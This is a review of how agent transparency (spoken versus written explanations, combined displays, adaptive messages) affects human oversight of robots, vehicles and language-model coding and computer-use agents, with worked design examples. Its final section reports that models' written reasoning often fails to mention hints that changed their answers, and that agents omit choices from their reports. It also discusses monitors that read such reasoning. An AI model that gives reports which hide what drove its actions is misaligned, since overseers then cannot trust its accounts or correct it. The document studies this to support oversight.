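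Whether a friendlier voice helps depends on how reliable the agent is. Suppose that Vehicle 2 proposes 100 detours, 90 good and 10 bad, and that a friendlier voice raises the operator's acceptance rate for both kinds by 15 percentage points. The operator then accepts 13.5 more good detours and 1.5 more bad ones. If rejecting a good detour wastes 10 minutes and accepting a bad one leaves the vehicle stuck for two hours, the voice saves 135 minutes but loses 180. With these delays, the extra trust saves time overall only if more than about 92% of the proposals are good. An explanation that helped the operator tell good detours from bad ones would save time at any level of reliability.

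### Do people believe a language model more when it speaks?

Language models can now produce fluent answers in a lifelike voice, and researchers have begun to test whether this makes the answers more believable. In an online experiment, Michelle Cohn and colleagues (2024) showed 2,165 people in the United States scripted answers that appeared to come from a language model. Some participants only read the answers, and others also heard them. The answers referred to their source as either "I" or "the system".

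People who heard the answers as well as reading them saw the system as more human-like and rated its information as more accurate. The system's use of "I" also raised ratings of accuracy and lowered ratings of risk, but only for one of the subjects covered. The study compared text with text plus speech, so it does not show the effect of speech alone. Adding a voice raised the accuracy ratings without adding any evidence that the information was right, which is a reason for caution when designing a spoken agent.

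In two experiments, Christine Anderl and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge the credibility of information that was either accurate or partly wrong. The same information appeared to come from a text chatbot, a voice assistant or an online encyclopedia. People were better at detecting errors in the encyclopedia's static text than in the chatbot's text or the voice assistant's speech, whether or not the sources carried familiar brand names.

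A text chatbot also made errors harder to detect, so speech was not the whole problem. Anderl and colleagues attribute the effect to the conversational form. That would be consistent with Bogg's experiment, in which people followed the teammate's riskier advice more often when they heard it than when they read it, but that experiment compared speech and text without a conversation. For Vehicle 2, a plain table showing the depth, the time of the reading and the vehicle's limit may help the operator spot an old reading that they would miss in a smooth spoken or typed reply.

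First-person wording can also make people more careful. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, most of whom saw answers from a fictional search engine based on a language model. When the text began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and answered more questions correctly. They seemed to improve because they relied less on the system's wrong answers, although they still accepted some. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

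The word "I" therefore raised belief in one experiment and reduced it in another, because there it introduced a doubt. The phrase helps only if Vehicle 2 is more likely to be wrong when it uses the phrase. Otherwise operators may come to ignore it, as they do frequent false alarms.

### Different answers for different outcomes

| Outcome | Effect of human-like features | How strong the evidence is |
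|---|---|---|
| Liking | Usually higher, even when the features are useless or misleading | Strong, from pooled studies and many single experiments |
| Trust | Often higher, especially with voices and polite manners, but unchanged by the dashboard robot | Moderate |
| Calibrated trust | Often worse, because trust rises or persists without regard to accuracy; honest first-person doubt can improve it | Moderate for advice, little for supervising robots |
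| Understanding | Better when a look or movement shows the agent's intention; otherwise largely untested | Limited |
| Performance | No average benefit; better with good timing and informative gaze, worse with distraction or mismatched gestures | Mixed |

Vehicle 2 could use one clear synthetic voice, name itself in each message and wait for a pause unless the matter is urgent. It could say "I'm not sure" when its data show that a reading is doubtful. A face, compliments or the use of "we" would be added only if they helped the operator in the same inspection-video test used for spoken reasons.

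## What happens when the operator gets several kinds of transparency at once?

Suppose the plant operator's screen already gives the reason for a detour, "Water too deep". If the designer has a voice read the same words aloud, that adds a channel but no content. The designer could instead add content on the same channel by also printing "Detours: vehicle decides" on the screen, or add both by having a voice announce that message while the screen shows the reason.

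Different kinds of added transparency place different demands on the operator. A repeated message adds no new information, although the redundancy effect may make it distracting. A new message takes time to understand, whether the operator sees or hears it, and may be unnecessary. Most experiments on combined transparency have added content to a screen, so they can't show the effect of adding another channel, such as sound.

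### A robot that shows its picture of the human

Lakhmani (2019), in *Transparency and Communication Patterns in Human-Robot Teaming*, tested what happens when a robot reports on its human partner as well as on itself. Lakhmani recruited 49 people in Florida and analysed the data from 40, whose average age was 21. Lakhmani excluded six people because of equipment or experimenter errors, one who gave incomplete information and two who were outliers.

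Participants worked with a simulated robot that searched a building while they watched the street outside on another monitor. They clicked a button to identify each person, vehicle, obstacle or intruder, and an event counted as missed if they didn't respond within six seconds. Each session lasted about six minutes and had 28 events.

The robot always used icons to show its own goal, reasoning and predicted outcome. In half of the sessions, it also showed its estimate of the participant's goal, reasoning and predicted outcome (robot-of-human transparency). In half of the sessions, it also asked questions, and participants had to click at each event to say whether their priority was keeping information flowing or keeping the robot safe. Everyone worked with all four combinations, in varying order.

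| Average per session | Robot's reasoning, no questions | Robot's reasoning, with questions | Robot's and human's reasoning, no questions | Robot's and human's reasoning, with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct identifications, out of 28 | 27.30 | 26.28 | 26.58 | 26.70 |
| Missed targets | 0.58 | 1.25 | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| Situation awareness questions correct | 66.4% | 67.0% | 67.4% | 66.9% |
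| Workload, out of 100 | 43.7 | 42.4 | 44.2 | 47.3 |

Overall, the questions increased the average number of missed targets from 0.84 to 1.15. The difference was significant but small, about one extra miss every three sessions. Lakhmani attributes the increase to divided attention, since people had to look at the other screen to answer.

People missed the fewest targets with the simplest robot. Adding either the questions or information about the robot's understanding of the human roughly doubled the misses, but adding both caused no more misses than adding one. This pattern is uncertain. Lakhmani reports a significant interaction for correct identifications, but F = 3.97 gives a p-value of about 0.053, just above the usual cut-off, and the interaction for misses was weaker.

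Participants nevertheless rated the robot that asked questions as more likeable (3.33 against 3.14 out of 5), more intelligent (3.91 against 3.67) and more lifelike (2.87 against 2.67). Their trust and workload ratings did not differ significantly. The robot's picture of the human had no significant effect on any of these ratings.

The picture also did not significantly improve situation awareness. On questions about reasons and priorities, people scored 76.6% with the picture and 72.1% without it (p = 0.07). One of these questions asked for the participant's own current priority, which the robot was displaying, so some people may have remembered the answer from the screen. Lakhmani also describes a moderate effect on questions about future outcomes, but the averages were almost equal, at 43.4% and 43.1%. The reported test result is identical to the one for reasons and priorities, which suggests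 a copying error.

The robot's picture of the human may have had little effect because it was never wrong. People already knew their own priorities, and the task didn't depend on their checking whether the robot knew them too. At the plant, the line "Pump-house video: operator checks" matters most when the operator thinks somebody else is checking the video. A better test would include some misunderstandings for people to catch.

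The experiment also did not answer the question about visual and auditory signals that Lakhmani and colleagues raised in 2016, because the robot's reports and questions were all visual and people answered by clicking. Lakhmani suggests that spoken answers might remove the loss in performance. In no condition did the robot report only its understanding of the human, so the experiment can't show whether such reports would work alone.

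### Status on the robots, at the edge of the screen, or both

An operator with several robots has to know what each one is doing and what any second operator intends to do with them. Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction*, tested where on a screen this information should appear. Eighteen students worked in pairs in the same room as nine real robots. Each pair used tablets to direct the robots and had eight minutes to get them to push six objects to a goal, for up to eight points.

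One display showed each robot's task and heading on the robot itself in the tablet's camera view. The other used panels at the edge of the screen to list all the robots and objects, flag faults and record the partner's last three actions. Each pair played once with each display alone, once with both and once with neither. *On Multi-Human Multi-Robot Remote Interaction* (Patel, Sonar and Pinciroli, 2021) repeated the comparison with 14 students who controlled simulated robots through a web browser.

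| Result | Shared space, real robots | Remote, simulated robots |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite display | Both | Both |
| Best rated for understanding the robots | On the robots | Both |
| Best rated for understanding the partner's intentions | Both | Both |
| Highest overall trust | Edge of the screen | Both |
| Least effort | Both | On the robots |
| Points scored | No significant difference | No significant difference |

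Judging from the published scores, all 18 people in the shared space and 13 of the 14 remote operators ranked the combined display first. In the shared space, ten people preferred status on the robots to the edge panels, and eight preferred the panels.

These experiments provide little evidence about performance. Pairs earned points jointly, so the samples were only nine pairs in one experiment and seven in the other. Pairs also improved with practice over their four games. In the remote version, most pairs finished the task early, which left little room for a better display to raise their scores.

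The edge panels also added content and a new way to coordinate to the combined display, both of them visual. Only the panels covered robots outside the current view, and they let people reserve an object so that their partner would leave it alone. People may have liked the combination for these additions rather than for showing the same status in two places.

In the shared space, people rated their understanding of the robots lower with the combined display than with either display alone. Remote operators rated their understanding highest with the combined display. Patel and colleagues suggest that people in the shared space were busy avoiding collisions with robots and with each other. Differences in the equipment, the participants and some of the rating scales could also explain the results.

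One comparison in the remote research did involve sound. Another 14 students could talk to their partners over a video call, see their partners' actions on the screen, do both, or neither. They rated the combination best. Talking alone worked better than the screen alone for understanding the partner's intentions, but the screen worked better for understanding the robots. However, the students were talking to another person, who could say anything, so the comparison changed the content of the information as well as the channel.

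For the plant, these results support a short status label beside each vehicle's marker and a panel that lists all three vehicles, including any outside the visible part of the map. Operators would probably like this arrangement, but it is unknown whether they would find more leaks with it.

### Can more reasoning make people check less?

In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) report two experiments with the convoy task mentioned earlier. They found that how carefully operators examine the agent's suggestions when given more reasons depends on whether they can use the extra information.

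Participants supervised a convoy of three simulated vehicles while watching for targets. When the convoy approached possible trouble, a software agent called RoboLeader recommended a detour, and participants accepted or rejected it. A commander sent them messages saying whether the danger on the original route was real. RoboLeader was right only 66% of the time, so anyone who always agreed would have been wrong about a third of the time. Wright and colleagues call such unchecked acceptance automation-induced complacency.

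One group saw only the recommendation. A second group also saw the reason, such as dense fog, and a third saw both the reason and when the information had arrived. The messages appeared in the same window for every group, so the content varied within a single channel.

In the first experiment, the map showed possible hazards only on the convoy's current route. Giving operators the reason reduced their complacency. Adding the time made them complacent again, worsened their performance and left their trust poorly calibrated.

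Seeing the time of a report made participants doubt whether it was still accurate, and they had no good way to find out. If a fog report was an hour old, for example, the fog might have cleared. Participants also had no information about hazards on the proposed detour. Accepting RoboLeader's suggestion may have been easier than resolving the uncertainty.

In the second experiment, where the map showed possible hazards on both routes, access to the agent's reasoning had little effect on complacency. Differences between individuals mattered more. Wright and colleagues conclude that more information about the surroundings may offset some of the harm from ambiguous reasoning. That conclusion rests partly on comparing two separate experiments, which is weaker evidence than a comparison within one.

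For Vehicle 2, this complicates the case for printing the time of a depth reading. "Measured at 09:40" helps an operator who knows that a crew started pumping at 10:00, but an operator who doesn't know what has happened on the road since 09:40 may see the time, feel unsure and approve the detour anyway. The display could put a current camera image or a "Measure again" button beside the time, so that an unsure operator can check the road.

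### Should the agent adapt how much it explains?

An agent could also explain fully at first and say less later. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2022), in *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style*, compared this approach with three fixed styles in an online experiment with 72 people. Each person had ten minutes to search a simple virtual disaster site with a simulated robot and rescue eight victims. The robot sent text messages in one of the four styles.

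- The silent robot wrote only when it needed help.
- The transparent robot reported what it knew, what it was doing and what it suggested.
- The explaining robot added its reasons, for example that it was going to an area because it was the closest one left to search.
- The adaptive robot gave each reason once and then left it out. In the last five minutes, it sent only the most important messages.

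Everyone did the task twice with the same style. In one version, the person and the robot each had four victims to rescue and could work separately. In the other, they shared one list, and the robot needed help with some victims. The experimenters stopped each task twice to ask what the robot had done, was doing and would do next.

| Average score | Silent | Transparent | Explaining | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
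| Situation awareness, separate work | 18.1% | 42.4% | 47.1% | 44.1% |
| Situation awareness, shared work | 56.3% | 59.1% | 70.9% | 68.9% |
| Workload out of 100, separate work | 39.4 | 34.6 | 30.2 | 33.9 |
| Workload out of 100, shared work | 44.6 | 39.2 | 37.2 | 36.7 |

When people worked separately, all three robots that communicated more than the silent one significantly improved awareness. When they shared the work, only the explaining robot did significantly better than the silent one. But the adaptive robot scored only two points lower than the explaining one, so this is not good evidence that full explanations work better than adaptive ones. The scores for separate and shared work are hard to compare because some of the questions differed.

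People trusted the three talkative robots about equally, and more than the silent one. Communication style did not significantly affect workload or the team's performance. When people found victims, those with the explaining or adaptive robot left more of them for the robot to rescue than those with the silent robot did. Verhagen and colleagues treat this as reliance. The robot made no mistakes that would have made relying on it unwise, so the experiment can't show whether explanations helped people rely on it at the right times.

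Participants' understanding therefore did not measurably fall when the adaptive robot left out repeated reasons, but neither did their workload. The robot's advantage might be larger for an operator who has to look away from inspection video to read each message, but these participants had no separate task of that kind.

Vehicle 2 could follow the same rule by explaining the first detour around the flood in full and reporting later ones as "North track again". It would need to give a full explanation again for a detour with a new reason, and for the first detour after a shift change, because the new operator has not seen the earlier message. A "Why?" button would help anyone who has forgotten the reason. Cutting messages when time is short is riskier, since an unusual reason may matter most then.

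### When the channels disagree

When an agent uses more than one channel, the channels may carry inconsistent information. This can easily happen when separate programs produce the speech and the graphics, or when one of them updates late. Pramanick, Raggioli and colleagues (2024) distinguish two forms of the problem in *Effects of Incoherence in Multimodal Explanations of Robot Failures*.

In a contradiction, two parts of the explanation can't both be true. In one example, a robot says it failed to turn on a television because it could not find it, but the picture of what the robot saw has a box drawn around a television. In a dissociation, the parts neither conflict nor support each other. For example, the robot says it could not find the remote control, while the picture shows the television and gives no information about the remote.

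The plant operator would face a contradiction if the voice said "Water too deep" while the map showed the east road as dry. If the screen instead displayed Vehicle 2's battery level, that would be dissociation, and the operator might wonder whether the battery had something to do with the detour.

The experiment had only preliminary results when the paper appeared. The 74 people who passed the attention checks watched videos of a real robot failing at three household tasks, such as turning off a light when a chair blocked the switch. After each failure, a recorded voice, an annotated picture and a written plan explained what had gone wrong. Each person saw one coherent explanation, one with a contradiction and one with dissociation. The experimenters wrote all the explanations by hand.

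People's judgements of whether the explanation was correct and whether it was sufficient varied significantly with the type of explanation, but their judgements of whether something had gone wrong did not. Pramanick and colleagues report that contradictions contributed most to the differences in judged correctness.

That last finding needs checking. The paper gives a chi-square value of 30.75 for correctness and a residual for each combination of explanation and answer. The squared residuals should add up to at least 30.75, but they add up to only about 6.7. The analysis also seems to count each person's three answers as independent. It covers people's opinions of the explanations, so it does not show whether a contradiction made them misidentify the cause of the failure.

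Salem's experiments with mismatched gestures are better evidence that contradictions harm performance. Still, a contradiction can be useful if it exposes an error. If the agent says aloud that the road is flooded but the camera shows dry gravel, the operator has good reason to stop and check. Hiding the camera image to make the explanation more coherent would remove that warning.

Channels that agree can also mislead the operator, for example when the voice and the map both use the same faulty depth reading. One channel confirms the other only if their information comes from independent sources. The plant could generate Vehicle 2's speech and map label from a single record to prevent accidental conflicts, and keep the live camera image separate as a check on that record.

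### An experiment that would separate channel from content

To separate the two effects, an experimenter needs to vary channel and content independently. A factorial experiment does this by pairing every version of one with every version of the other. For the plant, the content could be either the reason for each detour or the reason plus a report on who is responsible for which task. The channel could be text, speech or both, with the same wording in each, for a total of six conditions.

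Each participant would work through all six in ten-minute sessions, in a balanced order. They would search real inspection video for leaks while supervising three simulated vehicles with scripted reports. Each text message would appear in the same place and stay until the next one. Some proposed detours should be bad, and some of the reports on responsibilities should be wrong, so that people have a reason to check them.

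The main measure would be the number of leaks people missed, because any harm from extra messages should appear there. The experimenters would also count the bad detours people accepted and the good ones they rejected. They would use SAGAT to test whether people knew why a vehicle had turned and who had to act next. Participants would rate their workload after each session and give their preferences at the end.

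The numbers in this table are invented to show how to read the results.

| Channel | Leaks missed with reason only | Leaks missed with reason and responsibilities | Cost of the added content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Speech | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Text and speech | 5 | 7 | 2 |

The words stay the same down each column, so comparing its rows shows the effect of channel. Adding speech to the printed reason improves the result by one leak. Comparing cells across a row shows the effect of content. The added content worsens the result by three leaks in text but by one in speech, so the two factors interact. A designer could use that interaction to judge whether another channel lets the operator take in more information.

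It also determines how many people the experiment needs. Suppose that the number of missed leaks has a standard deviation of 4 in every condition, and that scores from the same person correlate at 0.5. The difference between two of a person's scores then also has a standard deviation of 4. For a 90% chance of detecting an average difference of two leaks at the usual 5% significance level, the approximate number of people is:

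n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × (4 ÷ 2)² = 10.5 × 4 = 42

The interaction compares two differences, so it involves four scores and more random variation. Its standard deviation is √(4 × 4² × (1 − 0.5)) = 5.66, which gives:

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × (5.66 ÷ 2)² = 10.5 × 8 = 84

A small correction for estimating the standard deviation raises the required sample to 86 people, and having equal numbers in each of the six condition orders raises it to 90. If the experiment lost the same share of people as Lakhmani's, it would have to recruit about 110.

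Lakhmani calculated that at least 36 people were needed for a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Under the assumptions here, 36 people would give only about an even chance of detecting the interaction. The required sample size also depends heavily on the assumed correlation. If the correlation were 0.2 instead of 0.5, the study would need 134 people instead of 84, so a pilot study should estimate the correlation first.

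Few plants have 110 operators, so most participants would have to be people trained for the experiment. A smaller follow-up with real operators could then check the most promising display. A seventh condition could test complementary presentation by printing the reason and speaking the responsibilities. Reporting responsibilities without reasons, in each of the three channels, would add three more conditions and show whether such reports work alone, which Lakhmani's experiment left open.

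## Do the findings hold for software agents built on language models?

Software agents built on language models include coding agents, which edit program files and run commands, and computer-use agents, which click and type in ordinary applications. Vehicle 2 reports a few kinds of event, mostly in a sentence or two, but these agents can write thousands of words during a single job. Few of the experiments on robots and vehicles involved such long messages or such loose supervision.

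### What current agents show

Claude Code is a coding agent that runs in a terminal, a window for typed commands. Anthropic's 2026 documentation describes a screen called agent view, which lists all of a person's background jobs. Jobs that need the person appear near the top, and each row shows the job's name, age and current activity. The person can open a small panel to read the agent's question, or open the whole conversation, where the agent posts a short recap of what happened while they were away. Claude Code also sends a notification when a job needs input, finishes or fails.

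The working agent writes only some of these lines. While it works, its row shows text from its recent output, updated at most once every 15 seconds. A smaller language model writes a new summary at the end of each turn and every few minutes during a long one, so the operator often reads one model's summary of another model's account.

The operator also chooses how often the agent must ask for permission, according to Anthropic's guide to permission modes. In plan mode, the agent investigates and writes a plan, which the operator can edit, approve or send back. In manual mode, it asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, the default in recent versions, a separate model reviews the actions instead of the operator. Anthropic warns that auto mode does not guarantee safety. It spares the operator a stream of requests that could lead to alarm fatigue,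 but the operator also sees fewer of the agent's decisions.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, offers similar choices. OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* lists four settings for reasoning summaries: automatic, concise, detailed or none. *Codex app settings* describes options for when completion notifications appear and how much command output people see. According to *Computer Use*, Codex asks before it uses an application and may ask again before a sensitive or disruptive action. If the owner allows it, Codex can keep working after the computer locks, when nobody is looking at the screen.

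| What the operator sees | What it discloses |
|---|---|
| Plan | The intended steps, sometimes with reasons and expected results |
| Action log | What the agent has done and is doing (SAT level 1) |
| Reasoning summary | Why it chose those actions (SAT level 2) |
| Permission mode or approval request | Who decides, which belongs to robot-of-human transparency |
| Notification | That the agent has finished, failed or stopped to wait |

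### How the job differs from a control room

Nuclear operators and pilots watch a process continuously, whereas the operator of a coding agent starts a job, leaves, and looks in occasionally. *AgentGUI* (2026), which presents a tool for managing groups of agents, describes jobs that last hours or days and points out that studying their records uses up some of the time the agent was supposed to save. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) argues that many waits are brief and unpredictable, but most oversight tools assume the user has time for a deliberate inspection.

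A fast response therefore often matters less than it did in the alarm experiments. If the operator answers a coding agent two minutes late, the agent usually just loses two minutes. The operator's harder task is to remember what the job was about before approving the next step.

This becomes difficult with many agents. Suppose one person runs 12 agents and each needs a decision every 20 minutes. That makes 36 interruptions an hour, or one every 100 seconds on average. If each takes a minute to understand, the person spends 36 minutes of every hour on them.

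The operator's other work also differs, since the plant operator watches video, which is visual but not verbal, while people who use coding agents often read or write while they wait. In the simple version of Wickens's model, a difficult writing task and an easy message together score 3 for demand. Text shares all four resource dimensions with writing, for a total of 7 out of 8. Speech shares two (stage and code), for a total of 5, and a tone shares only the stage, for a total of 4. Speech should still interfere less than text, but both score one point worse than they did when the other task was watching video.

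Operators of software agents have one clear advantage because much of the evidence is on a computer they can reach. Someone supervising a coding agent can open the changed file, whereas the plant operator cannot measure the water on the east road.

### Choosing a message and channel at each stage

*Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (Li, Chiossi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design space with three dimensions, which maps the choices available to a designer.

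- **Transparency** is what the message discloses. Its three levels match those of the SAT model, except that planned actions belong to level 3 instead of level 1.
- **Abstraction** is the scale of the task: a single action (operational), a short sequence of steps (tactical) or the overall goal (strategic).
- **Modality** is the channel: sight, hearing or touch.

Three dimensions with three options each give 27 combinations. For example, a delivery drone that beeps as it descends uses sound to convey its current state during a single action. A car can visually show future outcomes for the whole trip by projecting two possible routes onto the road. Li and colleagues offer these examples as illustrations and did not test them with users.

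To apply the design space to a software agent, suppose the plant asks one to move 1.2 million inspection records into a new database table and delete the old one. At 500 records a second, copying takes 40 minutes. The feedback channels listed in this table follow from the earlier experiments, but nobody has tested the whole sequence.

| Stage | Message | Transparency and abstraction | Channel and format |
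|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | "Copy the records, check the copy, then delete the old table. Deletion is permanent." | Future outcome, strategic | Text the operator can edit |
| Unclear instruction | "3,100 records have no vehicle number. Keep them as 'unknown' or leave them out?" | Reasoning, tactical | Tone, then text with two choices |
| Copying | "480,000 of 1.2 million copied. 24 minutes left." | Current state and prediction, operational | Progress bar, with no notification |
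| Failed check | "The copy is 212 records short. Stopped before deletion." | Current state, tactical | A different tone, then text |
| Approval | "Delete the old table? The last backup lacks 14 of today's inspections." | Future outcome, operational | Tone or phone vibration, then text |
| Operator returns | "All records copied. 3,100 marked 'unknown'. Old table deleted at 15:10." | Current state, strategic | Short text with a link to the log, also available as speech |

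The example also exposes some weaknesses in the design space. Li and colleagues call abstraction the "when" of communication, but the scale of a task doesn't determine when to send a message about it. They recommend short reports of current state while the agent is working, and suggest saving predictions for quiet moments. Waiting works for the 40-minute estimate, but it would be dangerous for the warning about the backup, which has to arrive before the deletion even though it concerns a single action.

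The modality dimension also doesn't distinguish between formats, so a tone and a spoken paragraph fall into the same category. None of the three dimensions covers who has to approve the deletion.

### A test with a real computer-use agent

*Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to this kind of supervision. Thirty people, with an average age of 22.6, solved arithmetic problems while a working computer-use agent copied students' scores into a spreadsheet. The experimenters instructed the agent to make two mistakes in every column of 16 entries. Participants did both jobs themselves in two eight-minute sessions, and used each of three displays in two more sessions.

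The chat display showed the agent's text messages in a window behind the arithmetic task. The side-text display added a small window that was always visible and showed short summaries. Sidekick's small window also had a screenshot and a colour that changed from green to red as failed actions accumulated. When participants returned to the agent, Sidekick gave a spoken summary with a visual replay. While they watched the agent work, Sidekick read the agent's messages aloud, marked each action on the screen and played sounds such as clicks.

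| Average per session | No agent | Chat | Side text | Sidekick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total score | 115.2 | 148.4 | 138.6 | 162.4 |
| Spreadsheet score | – | 78.9 | 68.9 | 98.4 |
| Spreadsheet errors | – | 2.51 | 2.32 | 1.31 |
| Time per look at the agent | – | 12.8 s | 10.5 s | 8.6 s |
| Workload, out of 100 | 63.8 | 53.0 | 56.5 | 54.1 |

Spreadsheets were significantly better with Sidekick than with either text display. Total scores were significantly higher with Sidekick than with side text, but not significantly higher than with chat (p = 0.079). Arithmetic scores, trust, workload and time spent looking at the agent did not differ significantly between the three displays. Workload was lower with each display than without the agent.

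The size of the benefit depends on the scoring. A correct spreadsheet entry earned 3 points and a wrong one lost 12, so correcting a mistake was worth 15 points. Participants left 1.2 fewer errors with Sidekick than with chat, which accounts for about 18 of its 19.5-point advantage on the spreadsheet. With a 3-point penalty, the same corrections would have been worth about 7 points. A 12-point penalty is reasonable for a database deletion but too severe for a typing error in a draft.

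It is also unclear which part of Sidekick helped. Twenty-one participants credited the colours, but the window turned yellow only after more than three failed actions in a row. Two wrong scores may not have changed the colour unless the software counted several failures for each. The spoken summary and replay may have revealed more of the mistakes than the colours did. Sidekick also paused the agent during summaries and after a long run of failures, which gave people extra time to intervene.

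Putting text at the edge of the screen did not help. One participant found it impossible to calculate and read the summaries at the same time, as multiple resource theory would predict. Another said the side-text window, which never changed colour, "made it seem everything was fine".

Sidekick added colour, pictures, speech, sounds and pauses at the same time, so the experiment does not compare visual with auditory feedback. There seems to be no direct comparison of the two yet for agents built on language models.

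### What people say about sound

In the Sidekick experiment, some participants found the changing colours distracting and suggested short sounds instead, while others thought speech was unnecessary when they were already watching the agent. One liked being able to return to the arithmetic and still hear what the agent did.

In interviews for *LipCoder* (2026), a toolkit that adds speech and sound to programming, sighted programmers rarely found sound a useful replacement for visual information. But they liked sounds that tracked a long-running process, because they could leave the screen and still know how far it had got. Voices that differed in gender or seemed to come from the left or right took effort to interpret and added little.

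These are opinions, and the programmers were not supervising an agent that might make mistakes. Still, their reasons fit what Donmez and colleagues found with drones, where a continuous sound helped people follow a gradual change. In the database job, an operator could learn from a progress sound that copying had slowed, but not that 212 records were missing.

### When the reasoning is too long to speak

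If the agent's written record of the database job ran to 4,000 words, it would take 17 minutes to read and 22 minutes to hear at the average rates given earlier. Hardly anyone would do either, but a reader can search for "delete" and check the lines around it in a few seconds. Someone with a speech-only agent has to rely on a summary. A 60-word summary is 1.5% of the record's length, and the agent or another program selects what goes into it.

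If the summary omits the 3,100 records without a vehicle number, the listener has no reason to ask about them. Speech also conveys exact text poorly. A table called "inspection_log" sounds almost the same as one called "inspections_log", and the difference matters when the agent is about to delete one of them. Comparing two versions of a file is much harder by ear than side by side on a screen.

Showing everyone the full reasoning can also cause problems. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* cites research in which long reasoning traces could impair people's performance and leave them with a poor sense of how well they were doing.

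A speech-only agent can recover some of this by answering questions and keeping a written record for later. Its summary should begin with anything the operator cannot undo and any assumption the agent made, because missing these can be harmful. For the database job, "I marked 3,100 records as unknown" is more important to include than an account of how the copying worked.

### Operators with impaired sight or hearing

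Many blind operators use a screen reader, which turns text into speech or braille. Unlike with a speech-only agent, they can move through the text line by line, repeat a word or jump to a heading. Experienced users often set the voice much faster than ordinary speech. All of this depends on the agent producing well-organized text.

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes a screen reader mode that replaces boxes and animations with labelled lines of text and never relies on colour alone. The mode presents changes to a file one line at a time, with a plus or minus sign for each added or removed line. A bell sounds when the agent finishes a reply, when it needs an answer and when a tool that has run for more than five seconds finishes. The bell is the same for all three events, so the listener has to check whether the agent needs an answer or has finished.

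Anthropic's *Use Claude Code CLI with a screen reader* warns that some terminals mute the bell by default. The bottom of a conversation normally shows how many background jobs are waiting for input, but screen reader mode hides this count. A blind operator running several agents therefore loses a cue that sighted operators get without opening another screen.

Unclear or brief status messages leave some programmers unsure what a coding assistant is doing. *Screen Reader Programmers in the Vibe Coding Era* (2025) describes an assistant that announced "Action required" when it needed permission to run a command, then kept announcing "Progress". One programmer asked whether they were supposed to run the command now. Another said that if they missed a brief notification, they did not know what had happened. Some found continuous notifications distracting, so adding more would not solve the problem.

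In *Morae* (2025), participants were more confident that an action had worked when the agent gave audio feedback at each step and confirmed that the task was complete. They compared it with OpenAI's Operator, which showed its work through images streamed from a remote computer. Their screen readers could not inspect those images, so they had to rely on Operator's own report of the result. One participant asked for customizable sounds and another for touch signals.

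Deaf operators need a visual or tactile equivalent for every tone and spoken message, such as a flash, a vibration or a caption that stays on the screen. People who are deaf and blind may depend on braille and vibration. Microsoft's *Accessibility* guide for the code editor Visual Studio Code describes signals that people can receive as sounds or as announcements to a screen reader or braille display. Users can also read an agent's chat replies one character at a time, which would let them tell "inspection_log" from "inspections_log".

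Presenting the same information both visually and through sound may be a matter of preference for an individual operator, but a workplace with several operators needs it so that each person can choose a channel they can use. The experiments on software agents have tested this very little, and none of those described here reports results for deaf operators.

### The report may not match the cause

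Every channel, whether text, speech or pictures, conveys only what the agent reports, which may not be what drove its action. Making the report clearer does not make it more accurate.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how often language models' written reasoning disclosed what had influenced their answers. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note suggesting a particular answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time, so someone reading the reasoning usually would not have learned why the answer changed.

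Both models are old, and a hint in a quiz is a much simpler influence than those in a long database job, so the percentages may not apply to current agents. However, in December 2025, Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that automated monitors generally detected problems better when they could read a model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions and answers. Operators should therefore take a worrying line in the reasoning seriously, but should not treat the absence of one as proof that nothing is wrong. Operators who see only a summary of the reasoning have even less evidence to judge by.

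Agents can also leave important choices out of their reports. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a test of whether monitoring programs can find such choices in the record of a long job and point to the evidence. These include assumptions the agent made when its instructions were incomplete and departures from what the user asked for. In the database job, marking 3,100 records as "unknown" without asking would be such a choice.

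The best protection is evidence from a source other than the agent. Sidekick's colours came from a separate model that compared screenshots taken before and after each action. That model can also be wrong, but it doesn't just repeat the agent's report. A stronger check is to have the database count the records in both tables before anyone approves the deletion. OpenAI's *Computer use* advises developers to keep a human in the loop for high-impact actions, and that person should see the two counts beside the agent's request.
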